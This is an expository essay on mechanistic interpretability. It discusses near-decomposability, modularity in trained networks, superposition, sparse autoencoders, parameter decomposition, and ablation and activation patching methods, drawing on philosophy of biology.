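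Ylikoski thinks a failed localisation may be more informative than a successful one, provided the hypothesis was simple. A complicated hypothesis can fail in so many ways that it is hard to tell which assumption was wrong. Repeated failure may also mean that researchers have misidentified the phenomenon. He quotes a suggestion that the "visual system" is a collection of fairly independent systems, most of which guide quick actions and contribute nothing to a conscious picture of the scene.

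The strategy allows one part to contribute to several abilities, but Ylikoski says it must be possible to understand what each part does in isolation. Bechtel and Richardson grade systems by how fully they meet this condition.

Aggregative systems, in which organisation makes no difference, are at one end of the range. In a nearly decomposable system, organisation matters, but what each part does depends mainly on the part itself, as with the inverters. In an integrated system, the other parts help determine what each part does, as with the subunits of haemoglobin, but the parts still have distinguishable jobs. In systems at the other end, no part has a recognisable job of its own.

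Bechtel and Richardson discussed connectionist networks, the term psychologists then used for artificial neural networks, as possible examples of this last kind. Scientists studying such systems had traditionally given up on finding mechanisms and settled for describing the behaviour accurately. *Discovering Complexity* offers another option, explaining the behaviour by the interactions of many simple components without assigning a function to each. Other researchers were more optimistic about finding functions inside networks. LibreTexts' *Architectural Connectionism An Overview* disputes a claim that brains and networks contain only "goo", on the grounds that researchers had interpreted the internal structure of several networks in detail.

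### The watchmakers

Simon illustrated his argument for why natural systems tend to be nearly decomposable with a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus. Both make watches with 1,000 parts, and telephone calls keep interrupting them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten units into a larger one, and joins ten of those into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only the unit he is working on.

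Suppose there is a 1% chance of an interruption whenever either man adds a part. Tempus's chance of finishing a watch he has started is 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 43 in a million, while Hora finishes a unit about nine times in ten. Simon calculated that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. According to a reading guide from MIT, this is wrong by a factor of two. If *p* is the chance of an interruption and *q* = 1 − *p*, the average number of parts a watchmaker has to add before completing *n* in a row is

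(1 − *q*<sup>*n*</sup>)/(*pq*<sup>*n*</sup>).

This gives about 2.3 million for Tempus and 10.6 for each of Hora's units. Hora needs 111 units, so his total is about 1,170, and Tempus takes roughly 2,000 times as long. Simon had counted five parts for each of Hora's attempts, although most attempts succeed and use ten.

Hora's advantage depends heavily on how often the telephone rings. If the chance of an interruption is 1 in 10,000, Tempus is slightly faster. He needs about 1,050 additions and Hora about 1,110, because Hora also has to join his units together.

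Simon concluded that complex forms evolve much more quickly when they can build on stable intermediate forms, so most complex systems we find will contain such forms. In *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, Povich and Craver answer the objection that evolution doesn't assemble organisms from finished components, one after another. They reply that Simon's point was about stability. If the parts of a system are nearly independent, damaging or repairing one need not disturb the others, so a system that survives random shocks will probably have parts like these.

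Simon wondered whether nearly decomposable systems seem common partly because people fail to notice or understand other kinds. He thought evolution was at least half of the explanation, but perhaps not all of it.

### Whether training favours modules

The premise about interruptions does not apply to gradient descent, the automatic procedure that sets a neural network's weights. Each adjustment starts from the complete network left by the previous one, and nothing falls apart in between. A network can therefore improve steadily without containing any stable units.

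Another of Simon's examples is closer to what happens in training. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. A thief trying combinations blindly would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average, but only 500 if the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting. Gradient descent gives something like a click for every weight at every step. But the best change to a weight depends on the current values of the other weights, while the correct setting of a dial is fixed. So the speed of training is not evidence that the trained network is nearly decomposable.

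The premise about stability may partly apply to neural networks. Engineers sometimes train them with dropout, which switches off random neurons at each step, so training favours networks that tolerate damage. This might encourage independent modules, but it might also encourage spare copies of everything.

Experiments with simulated evolution suggest that other conditions matter too. In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved small logic circuits. The circuits usually did not become modular when the goal was fixed, but they did when the goal kept changing and each new goal contained the same subproblems. In 2013, Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson found that modules also appeared when networks were penalised for every connection. A language model learns many tasks with subproblems in common, which is a little like Kashtan and Alon's changing goals, but ordinary training penalises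 extra connections little or not at all.

Engineers can also divide a network into parts in advance and let training determine what each part does. Bechtel describes a 1991 network by Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan and Andrew Barto that had three separate subnetworks and a fourth that selected which of them would respond. The network's task was to report either the identity of a letter or its location. During training, a subnetwork with no hidden layer took over the location task, and one with a hidden layer took over identification.

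### How modular trained networks are

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Daniel Filan, Stephen Casper and colleagues looked for modules in ordinary networks. They treated each network as a graph, with the size of each weight as the strength of a link, and used an algorithm to sort the neurons into groups that were as weakly connected to each other as possible.

They scored the result with a standard measure called the normalised cut. A group's score is the total strength of the links leaving it divided by the total strength of all the links at its members, with internal links counted twice, once for each end. The network's score is the sum of the group scores, and a low score means that the groups are nearly separate. In the example of the two rooms, the links leaving each room add up to 0.02 and all the links at its cubicles add up to 0.82, so each room scores about 0.024 and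 the building about 0.049. If the wall conducted heat as well as the partitions do, the building would score 1.

A network with a few very large weights might get a low score by chance, so Filan and colleagues also compared trained networks with random ones that had the same distribution of weights. The trained networks were usually easier to divide than untrained ones, and often easier than the random networks with matching distributions. In an earlier version of the study, they found that simple networks were much more modular when trained with dropout, which gives some support to the argument from stability.

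However, a network can be more modular than a random one without being very modular. Satvik Golechha, Dylan Cope and Nandi Schoots later applied a similar method to trained networks and found that the groups were still heavily entangled. They made the groups more separate by penalising connections between them during training. Filan and colleagues had also found ways to encourage modularity, with little loss of accuracy in simple networks.

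A group of closely connected neurons need not perform a single operation, so these scores are only indirect evidence about working parts. In 2021, Róbert Csordás, Sjoerd van Steenkiste and Jürgen Schmidhuber tested functions more directly by searching for the weights a network needed for a particular operation. They found that networks often used different weights for the same operation in different contexts, whereas an engineer would normally build one module and reuse it.

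Simon's definition also does not fully fit a network that passes its input through each layer only once, because the layers, unlike rooms, have no time to settle before they affect one another much. A low score still means that the links between groups are weak compared with the links inside them. But an investigator cannot always ignore those weak links, because later layers may amplify a small effect.

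### Transformers with most of their weights removed

In 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried changing the network to make it easier to study part by part. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small language models in which nearly all the weights were zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. Throughout training, they kept the largest weights and set the rest to zero.

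They then gave the models simple tasks involving computer code and, for each task, removed as many components as they could while keeping performance above a fixed standard. The remaining circuits were much smaller than those found with the same method in ordinary transformers that predicted text about equally well.

One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In one sparse model, an early neuron responded to both kinds of mark and another distinguished between them. A later attention head used the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copied the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where the model used it to choose the closing mark. Gao and colleagues could draw the whole circuit and say what each part did.

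For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the team had not found a way to make the sparse models very large while keeping their circuits easy to understand. The sparse models were also far more expensive to train than ordinary ones of similar ability, and much less capable than the leading language models of the time.

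These results show that gradient descent can produce small, readable circuits for simple tasks when connections are scarce. It is less clear what they imply for ordinary networks, which may do the same tasks differently. Even if each circuit is small, the whole network may still not be nearly decomposable, because circuits for different tasks may share components. Other researchers leave the network as it is and use methods such as sparse autoencoders and parameter decomposition to look for better units than neurons.

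### Philosophers who think decomposition fails

Some philosophers think that studying a system part by part fails in living systems. Silberstein and Chemero (2013), in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, argue that localisation and decomposition define mechanistic explanation, and that some good explanations in neuroscience use neither. Mechanists must therefore either broaden their definition or accept that some biological explanations are not mechanistic. A sequel, *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences 2.0*, adds that a broader definition may no longer distinguish mechanistic explanations from other causal ones.

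Hölken (2024) argues in *Mechanistic Explanations in the Cognitive Sciences* that mechanistic explanations treat the brain like a light switch connected to a bulb. They assume that the structure stays fixed while the phenomenon unfolds, that effects do not act back on their causes, and that small-scale and large-scale events do not cause one another. He thinks complex natural systems rarely meet all three conditions.

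His main example is the superior colliculus, a part of the brain that directs eye movements. Each neuron there is most active when the eyes are about to move to a particular place. In 1988, Choongkil Lee, William Rohrer and David Sparks deactivated a small patch of these neurons in monkeys. The monkeys could still look accurately at the place for which those neurons were most active. When they tried to look at nearby places, their eyes landed too far from that first place.

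A simple average can reproduce both results. Suppose neurons that prefer positions 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 have activities of 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1, and the eyes move to the average position, weighted by activity. Silencing the neuron for position 10 leaves the average at 10, because the remaining activities are symmetric around that position. If the target is at 11, the neurons for positions 9 to 13 have these activities instead. Silencing the neuron for position 10 then moves the average from 11 to about 11.3, away from the silenced neuron's position.

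Hölken concludes that no neuron acts as a module and that the explanation should refer to the pattern of activity across the whole population. The experiment does rule out the idea that a single neuron or small patch is responsible for each place. But an explanation based on the average assigns an operation to every neuron and describes how the contributions combine, so a mechanist could reasonably call it mechanistic.

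Bechtel had made a similar reply in 1997 to Timothy van Gelder, whose example was the governor James Watt used to keep a steam engine at a steady speed. As the engine speeds up, two spinning arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve. Van Gelder contrasted this with a computer program that would measure the speed and calculate a correction in separate steps. Bechtel agreed that the governor's parts do not match the program's steps, but pointed out that the wheel, the arms and the valve still do different jobs. Researchers may therefore have to discover which operations a system performs instead of assuming it performs the ones an engineer would choose.

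Critics also tend to compare two extremes, completely isolated modules and a system in which everything affects everything else. Bechtel's example of a system in between is the macaque visual system. A 1991 map by Daniel Felleman and David Van Essen showed 32 areas and about a third of the possible connections between them, yet different areas still seem to specialise in such things as colour, shape and movement. *Getting over Atomism* likewise argues that a system may be decomposable even if the behaviour of its parts depends on context. A brain area might perform different operations in different contexts, and an account that specifies the context can include them all.

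Feedback is a poor reason to reject mechanistic explanations, since Bechtel and Richardson's integrated systems contain it. A better reason is that a system's structure can change. Brains rewire themselves, but if they do so slowly compared with an eye movement, a researcher explaining a single movement can treat the structure as fixed. Hölken accepts that mechanisms may best explain some general phenomena, such as how neurons produce electrical pulses, but doubts that they can explain why a particular neuron responded as it did on a particular occasion.

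His example of wolves is harder for mechanists. When prey becomes scarce, wolves may start to hunt in packs, and no wolf has a fixed role in bringing about the change. Povich and Craver allow for mechanisms with no intermediate groups, in which many simple parts interact to produce the behaviour of the whole. The pack may be one of these, but then calling it a mechanism tells an investigator very little about how to study it. This is close to the sequel's criticism of broad definitions.

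### The objection applied to AI

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott apply the objection to neural networks in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that a large model is a complex system with a huge number of weak connections, and that scientists study such systems from the top down. Meteorologists, for example, do not forecast the weather by following individual molecules. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons, which researchers can use to detect and change a model's behaviour without tracing its circuits.

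This is good advice against starting with single neurons, but a top-down account also needs something like Simon's second proposition. A meteorologist can describe a body of air by its temperature and pressure, without tracking its molecules, because the movements of individual molecules mostly don't matter. Researchers can describe a network by patterns across many neurons, instead of by its details, only if those details matter just as little.

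Hendrycks and Hiscott also mention that models often behave much the same after losing entire layers, and take this to mean that the organisation is more informative than the individual components. But as with the swapped layers, this may happen because layers contribute almost independently, in which case their organisation matters less.

Another argument is that an advanced AI model is probably too large to explain briefly. Its weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might take up less than a kilobyte. If so short an explanation were possible, the argument goes, engineers could probably have built a much smaller model. A short summary would also leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

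In his paper, Simon gives a partial answer by showing that a pattern of 64 letters can be described with only 35 symbols because the same blocks recur. A model's weights may also contain repetition, and they certainly store many facts. Someone can explain how a telephone directory works without reciting its numbers, even though the directory itself could not be made as short as the explanation. An investigator who has explained a model's typical behaviour may still have missed the links that matter only occasionally.

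Hendrycks and Hiscott support this worry with a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights. After months of work, researchers identified components that seemed to perform a particular task. When they changed the task's format slightly, those components performed worse, so other parts of the model were presumably involved.

Williams and colleagues reject the charge that mechanistic interpretability is reductionist. They say that mechanisms exist at many levels, from ecosystems to molecules, and that a mechanistic explanation need not treat the lowest level as the most important or the most real. A pattern across thousands of neurons can be part of a mechanism, just as a single neuron can. They also question whether a network has one true decomposition. Someone trying to detect deception and someone trying to control a model's outputs might usefully divide the same network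 in different ways.

This answers the complaint about starting at the bottom, but it doesn't show that large models have a good decomposition at any level. It could also make failure hard to recognise, if a researcher can always defend an unsuccessful division as suited to some other purpose. Williams and colleagues offer a standard that helps prevent this: a decomposition should support causal understanding, prediction and intervention. The Chinchilla components met this standard only partly, because they accounted for the task in one format but much less well in another.

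## Finding the working parts of a trained network

If the organisation of a system is usually harder to learn than its parts, we would expect people to learn the parts first. Anatomists, for example, had described the valves of the heart long before 1628, when William Harvey published his argument that blood circulates. In a trained network, the order seems to be reversed. Engineers can look up the exact strength of every connection, but nobody has an agreed list of the network's working parts. This may be the most serious problem for the claim that organisation is usually harder to learn.

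### Why neurons and attention heads fall short

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into three steps. Researchers break the network into simpler parts, propose what each part does and how it interacts with the others, and test the proposals. If a test fails, the proposals or the division into parts may be wrong.

Neurons were the obvious parts to start with, partly because neuroscientists had long treated the nerve cell as the basic unit of the brain. But many artificial neurons respond to several unrelated things. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues described one in an image-recognition network that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. According to Sharkey and colleagues, attention heads and nerve cells in real brains have the same problem.

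Later layers probably combine a neuron that responds to both cats and cars with other neurons to tell which of the two is present, since it is hard to see what use the rest of the network would have for the information that there is "a cat or a car". If so, the neuron contributes to several operations, and each operation needs several neurons.

### Three features in two neurons

Superposition would explain these mixed responses. Suppose a network has to keep track of three features with only two neurons, whose activations can be negative. We can treat the two activations as the coordinates of a point on a sheet of paper, and give each feature its own direction, 120 degrees from the other two:

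*d*<sub>1</sub> = (1, 0), *d*<sub>2</sub> = (−0.5, 0.87), *d*<sub>3</sub> = (−0.5, −0.87).

Each active feature moves the point in its own direction, by a distance equal to the feature's strength. To read a feature, a later neuron multiplies each coordinate by the matching number in that feature's direction and adds the results. If the strengths of the features are *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub> and *x*<sub>3</sub>, the reading for the first is

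*x*<sub>1</sub> − 0.5*x*<sub>2</sub> − 0.5*x*<sub>3</sub>,

because the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5. Each reading therefore contains the right feature plus −0.5 of every other active feature. The table shows the readings when each active feature has a strength of 1.

| Active features | Activations of the two neurons | Readings for features 1, 2, 3 | Readings with negatives set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
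| 1 | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | −0.5, 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

If only one feature is active, the network can recover it perfectly. If two are active, it recovers the right pair but at half strength, and if all three are active, they cancel out. Superposition therefore works well only if features are rarely active together. This is probably true of most features of text, since any one sentence is about very few of the things text can describe.

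The first neuron responds to all three features and the second to two of them, so neither is a working part for any one feature. Silencing the second neuron leaves feature 1 intact, but features 2 and 3 then both produce an activation of −0.5 in the first neuron and 0 in the second, so the network cannot tell them apart. An experimenter who removed the second neuron would find that the network could no longer distinguish these two features, but might struggle to say what the neuron was for.

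Small networks learn arrangements like this without anyone designing them. In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues trained networks to reconstruct their inputs after passing them through fewer neurons than inputs. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues trained a similar network with five features and two neurons. The directions in such networks often form a regular polygon. In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so each reading picks up about 0.31 of a neighbouring feature, and the network needs a threshold to filter this out. A network with thousands of neurons can fit far more features than neurons at angles close to 90 degrees, where the interference is close to zero.

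### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features are directions, researchers can look for those directions instead of studying neurons. The most popular tool for this has been the sparse autoencoder, a second, much simpler network that researchers train on activations recorded from the first.

The autoencoder begins by encoding a list *x* of activations as a much longer list *z*, whose entries are called latents. Each latent measures how far *x* points in a particular direction. The autoencoder then sets negative latents to zero, and in some versions keeps only a fixed number of the largest. Finally, it reconstructs the activations by multiplying each latent by a direction and adding the results. In symbols,

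*z* = ReLU(*Ex* + *b*) and *x̂* = *Dz* + *c*,

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, *x̂* is the reconstruction, and training determines the matrices *E* and *D* and the lists *b* and *c*. In the classic version, training minimises the loss

‖*x* − *x̂*‖<sup>2</sup> + *λ*(*z*<sub>1</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub> + … + *z*<sub>m</sub>).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises active latents, with a weight *λ* that the researchers choose. If *λ* is too large, setting every latent to zero minimises the loss. Researchers also fix the length of each direction in *D* at 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the directions.

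The two-neuron example shows how the penalty can pick out features. One autoencoder might have three latents, one for each feature's direction. Another might have four, one each for the positive and negative values of each neuron. Both can reconstruct any single feature perfectly. But for feature 2, the first uses one latent, with a penalty of *λ*, while the second uses two, with a penalty of 1.37*λ*. The penalties for feature 3 are the same as for feature 2, and the penalty for feature 1 is *λ* in both autoencoders, so training favours the three feature directions.

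Researchers then look at the inputs that activate each latent and try to label it. Many latents respond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a grammatical form.

### Splitting, absorption and what is left over

The features an autoencoder finds depend on how many latents researchers give it. A larger autoencoder often replaces one broad latent with several narrow ones, which is called feature splitting. For example, one latent for punctuation might become separate latents for commas, brackets and full stops. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) describes the extreme case, in which an autoencoder has one latent for every example in the training data. Its reconstruction would be excellent, but its latents would only be a memorised list of examples.

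Feature absorption is a related fault, which David Chanin and colleagues described in 2024. A latent that normally responds to words beginning with S may not activate on the word "short", because a latent for "short" activates instead. The first latent then has exceptions that its label does not mention. The penalty on active latents encourages this. Suppose the activity for "short" is the sum of two perpendicular vectors of length 1, one for the initial S and one for the particular word. Using a latent for each gives a penalty of 2*λ*, but a single latent pointing along their sum gives a penalty of only 1.41*λ*.

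The reconstruction is also incomplete. One way to measure how much is missing is to put the reconstructed activations back into the model and find the point in its training when it predicted equally badly. Bushnaq and colleagues report that using reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million latents on a single layer of GPT-4 reduced the model's performance to the level it had reached after 10% of its training computation.

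Even a good reconstruction may use the wrong features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four designs on artificial data with known features. Three of them accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the true features.

### Why a team at Google DeepMind changed course

These faults would matter less if the latents were still useful. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of this on a practical task, detecting when someone asks a chatbot for help with something harmful. They compared autoencoders with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that learn from labelled examples how much weight to give each activation.

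The team wanted a detector that would also work on prompts unlike those it was trained on. They tested it on new jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get round a chatbot's refusals, and on harmless requests that contained harmful text, such as a request to repeat the text in capitals. They expected a probe that used only a few latents to ignore accidental patterns in the training examples and so work better on new prompts.

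The ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new prompts. A probe using a single latent could not fit its training examples. A probe using about 20 latents could fit them, but it did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Linear probes also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstructions than on the original activations, so the autoencoder had apparently discarded relevant information.

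The latents did help the team find flaws in their data, such as harmful and harmless prompts ending in brackets at different rates. Correcting these flaws may have helped the ordinary probes too. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could detect such flaws about as well. The two studies share some authors, so they are not fully independent.

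Smith and colleagues gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority after this. They say the probe results alone would not have justified the change, but other groups had reported disappointing results on different tasks, and the successes were mostly in rather contrived settings. They still expect autoencoders to be useful for exploring unexplained failures in a model.

In the online discussion of these results, Sam Marks objected that the experiment was a poor test of whether autoencoders find a complete set of features, because even a perfect set of understandable features might not make a classifier work better on new prompts. This objection to the comparison of probes is reasonable, but it does not explain why the reconstructions lost information. The results may also depend on the choice of harmful intent as the target, since the model may not represent it as a single feature.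 The results are therefore better evidence about how useful the latents are than about whether they are working parts.

### Splitting the weights instead

Braun and colleagues proposed dividing the network's weights, which do the computing, instead of its activations, which are the results. They write all of a network's weights as one long list and split it into components, each of which is itself a list of the same length. The method looks for components that meet three criteria:

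1. Faithfulness: the components add up to the original weights.
2. Minimality: the network needs as few components as possible to reproduce its output on any one input.
3. Simplicity: each component uses as little of the network's machinery as possible.

For example, a network might store the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over several layers. A single component could contain all of these weights. Removing that component should not change the network's output on an input unrelated to the sky.

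The method, called attribution-based parameter decomposition, estimates how much each component contributes to the output on a given input. It adds together the components that contribute most, runs the network with only the resulting weights, and adjusts the components to bring the output closer to the original network's output. It also penalises components that don't add up to the original weights or that are too complicated.

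The two-neuron example shows what the criteria do. These weights place the three features in the two neurons:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 |

We could divide the table into rows, one for each neuron, or into columns, one for each feature. Both divisions are faithful, because the pieces add up to the whole table. But features 2 and 3 need both rows, while every feature needs only one column, so the columns are the more minimal division. Braun and colleagues point out that some standard ways of splitting a matrix, such as singular value decomposition, cannot find these columns. Here they would find at most two pieces.

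The method was tested on three kinds of small network for which the right answer was known. The first kind stored five features in two neurons in one version, and forty features in ten neurons in another. The method found a component for each feature that pointed in almost exactly the right direction, although the components were between 6% and 11% too small. The second kind calculated 100 simple functions with 50 neurons, and the method largely separated the functions even though they shared neurons. Removing half of the components made little difference to the output as long as the ones that matched the active inputs remained. In the third kind, the functions were spread over two layers. The method still worked, but more of the components mixed two functions.

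Researchers often had to adjust the method's settings a great deal to achieve these successes, and they could tell which settings were good because they already knew the right answer. This limits what the successes prove about ordinary networks, where researchers have no known answer to check their settings against.

### From toy networks to a language model

The original method was also impractical for large networks, because each component took up as much memory as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) used much smaller pieces. Each piece belongs to one weight matrix, measures how far the incoming activity points in one direction, and adds a proportional amount of activity in another.

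The new method trains a set of small extra networks to predict which pieces of the main network are needed for each input, then removes the others by random amounts and checks that the output stays the same. This is a stricter test than removing all the unneeded pieces together, because two pieces might have effects that cancel out, so that removing both changes nothing but removing only one changes the output. The method found the right pieces in all of the earlier toy networks and in two harder ones on which the old method had performed poorly.

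In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues extended this approach to an entire small language model, with four layers and 67 million weights. They added a search for the combination of supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal would do the most damage, and trained the pieces to withstand that removal. This produced about 10,000 pieces in regular use, and the model needed about 205 of them, or 2%, for each token.

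Many of the pieces had recognisable roles. One responded to the word "it" and another to words such as "and" and "but". Most pieces in the attention layers were spread over several heads. For example, Bushnaq and colleagues found that a pair of pieces running through several heads made one head in the second layer attend mainly to the previous token. Researchers would normally call this a previous-token head. Removing the pair's contribution eliminated attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them.

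The method also seems to avoid feature splitting. When the team halved, doubled or quadrupled the number of available pieces, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 by the count they used for this test. Two activity-based comparison methods used nearly all the latents they were given.

The pieces don't yet account for everything the model does. With all of them, the model predicted almost as well as the original. With only the pieces the method marked as important for each token, it predicted only as well as the original had after about 8–12% of its training. In the stress test, a short search for damaging combinations had a moderate effect, but a search sixteen times as long found combinations that changed the output drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a good decomposition has to survive every such attack, because an attacker can exploit random interference that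 hardly ever matters in practice. But they can't yet say how much resistance is enough.

### What each kind of part says about organisation

A list of active features shows what information is present at one point in the network, but not what produced it or what will use it. If two neighbouring layers each had 16 million latents, there would be 256 trillion possible links between them, and training an autoencoder does nothing to limit how many of them are real. Feature splitting adds still more. Researchers therefore need other methods, such as transcoders and attribution graphs, to work out how features affect one another.

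A piece of the weights includes some of the network's organisation, because it determines which pattern of activity it responds to and which it produces. Braun and colleagues describe their components as "steps in the neural network's algorithm" and distinguish them from representations of the input.

But even a complete list of steps may not show how they combine. Suppose two pieces feed a neuron that sets negative sums to zero, and one contributes −1 while the other contributes 1.5. Separately, they would make the neuron's activation 0 and 1.5, but together they make it 0.5, so the effect of each piece depends on the other. Bushnaq and colleagues have made only a preliminary study of such interactions in their model, and they say their explanations of its behaviour are incomplete for this reason. They have a list of thousands of pieces, many with sensible labels, but most of the work on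 how the pieces interact is still to be done. This gives some support to the claim that a system's organisation is harder to understand than its parts.

### Finding the parts and the organisation together

Nobody can recognise a working part without knowing something about its role, so researchers cannot find the parts first and study the organisation afterwards, as the objection requires. One could divide a network's weights into blocks of a thousand, just as one could cut a heart into cubes. The blocks would be faithful, in that they would add up to the original weights, but the network would probably need nearly all of them for every input. The pieces that Bushnaq and colleagues found are better because of how they work together. On any given input, most of them can be removed, in many different combinations, without much effect.

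Bechtel and Abrahamsen observe that biologists, too, often have to revise both the parts and the operations repeatedly before the two fit. Researchers may also propose provisional parts just to get started. Christian de Duve discovered the lysosome, a small body inside the cell, after an experiment on a liver enzyme failed unexpectedly. He concluded that the enzyme must be attached to some structure in the cell, so he had evidence of an operation before he identified the part.

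Biologists saw the Golgi apparatus before they knew its function. Palade's evidence that it was real was convincing because it placed the structure in a sequence, after the ribosomes, which make proteins, and before the packets that carry proteins out of the cell. The latents of an autoencoder are rather like the Golgi apparatus before Palade's work. They look like parts, but the method that reveals them might also have created them, and a recognisable label does not rule that out.

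As the objection shows, identifying the parts isn't always the easy step. In a trained network, it has taken years of work and remains unfinished. But the organisation isn't necessarily easier to find, because much of the difficulty in identifying the parts is working out what they do together.

If defenders of the comparative claim used this reply to count all the work of identifying parts as work on organisation, no evidence could count against them. To identify parts, Palade needed to know roughly where the Golgi apparatus fits in, but not how it sorts proteins. It seems fair to count that rough knowledge as part of finding the parts, and anything beyond it as work on the organisation. By this standard, nobody can yet say which will take longer in a large language model.

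### One correct decomposition or several

Researchers often write as if a network had one true set of parts that only had to be found. Sharkey and colleagues ask how best to carve a network "at its joints". Braun and colleagues think that components meeting their three criteria would deserve to be called the network's mechanisms. They point out that if a feature can be any property of the input, then "cat or car" is as good a feature as "cat". But a component of the weights for "cat or car" should appear only if the network has machinery for detecting that combination. The steady number of pieces in the 2026 study supports the idea of one true set, because it suggests that the network limits the number of parts, whatever number the researchers allow.

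Williams and colleagues reply that feature splitting looks like a failure only if one assumes there is one true set of features. A neuroscientist can treat the firing of a nerve cell as a single operation for one purpose, and as the work of many channels in the cell's membrane for another. Both descriptions are correct, and coarse and fine features might be related in the same way. Smith and colleagues also doubt whether a model contains a set of "true concepts". Marks agreed with a commenter who compared autoencoders to methods of sorting data into clusters, which can be useful without revealing the model's own categories.

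Parameter decomposition also involves judgement, because its three criteria can conflict and researchers have to decide how much each one counts. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a future version could provide a short, rough description or a longer, more accurate one, depending on what the user needs. A steady number of pieces doesn't guarantee that the method finds the same pieces each time.

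The nerve cell example shows that descriptions at different levels can both be true, but some decompositions conflict at the same level. For example, a neuron can be interpreted as an OR gate with one cut-off and an AND gate with another, and choosing a level of detail doesn't resolve the conflict. Several decompositions may be good, but not all are, since dividing a network into blocks of a thousand weights would be useless for almost any purpose. The case for a single correct decomposition would be much stronger if methods with different assumptions kept finding the same parts. Biologists reached this kind of agreement about the Golgi apparatus once biochemical evidence matched what they saw under the microscope.

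## Tracing how the parts of a trained network interact

Even if researchers agreed on a network's working parts, they would still have to find out how the effect of each part depends on the others. For two parts, A and B, they can run the network with both, with each one alone, and with neither. If *f* measures the output, the interaction between A and B is

*f*(both) − *f*(A only) − *f*(B only) + *f*(neither).

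When this is zero, each part adds the same amount to the output whether or not the other is present.

### Three ways to get an output of 10

Suppose the output is 10 with both parts, A and B, and 0 with neither. Their effects may add, so that A alone gives 6 and B alone gives 4. Both parts may be necessary, so that either one alone gives 0. Or either part alone may be enough to give 10.

| Case | A only | B only | Interaction | Loss from removing A | Loss from removing B |
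|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 6 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Both needed | 0 | 0 | +10 | 10 | 10 |
| Either enough | 10 | 10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

Removing one part at a time divides the credit correctly only when the parts' effects add. If the network needs both A and B to produce an output of 10, removing either one loses all 10, so each part gets credit for the whole output and the losses add up to 20. If either part is enough, removing just one changes nothing, so both look useless. An investigator can tell the three cases apart by also removing both parts together, because the interaction equals the sum of the two single losses minus the joint loss.

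The formula gives the same value if A and B change places, so it doesn't show which part affects which. The result also depends on how one measures the output. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, then converts the scores into probabilities. If two parts each add 2 to one name's lead over another, the interaction in the scores is 4 − 2 − 2 + 0 = 0, so their effects are additive. But the probability of the first name rather than the second is about 0.98 with both parts, 0.88 with only one and 0.5 with neither. The interaction is then about −0.28, which means the parts are partly redundant when measured this way.

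### Ablation and patching

To ablate a component, an experimenter runs the network normally, runs it again with the component's activation replaced by a fixed value, and compares the outputs. Zero is often a poor choice for that value. If a neuron's activation is always between 7 and 9, later layers may rely on its being about 8, and setting it to zero will disrupt them even if the neuron carried no useful information. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that zeros gave noisy results and instead used average activations, which remove what varies between inputs but keep what is constant.

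Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its value from a second input, rather than with an average. For example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary", but if Mary gives the drink, it should end with "John". The experimenter runs the model on the second sentence and saves the activations, then runs it on the first sentence again with one component's activation copied from the second. If the model's answer moves from "Mary" towards "John", that component carries information about which name to choose.

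The experimenter can also start with the second sentence and copy in an activation from the first, to see whether this restores the answer "Mary". The two directions can give different answers. In the table's additive case, removing A costs 6 and restoring A alone gains 6. When the network needs both parts, removing A costs 10 but restoring it alone gains nothing. When either is enough, removing A costs nothing but restoring it alone gains 10. The difference between the two results is

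[*f*(both) − *f*(B only)] − [*f*(A only) − *f*(neither)],

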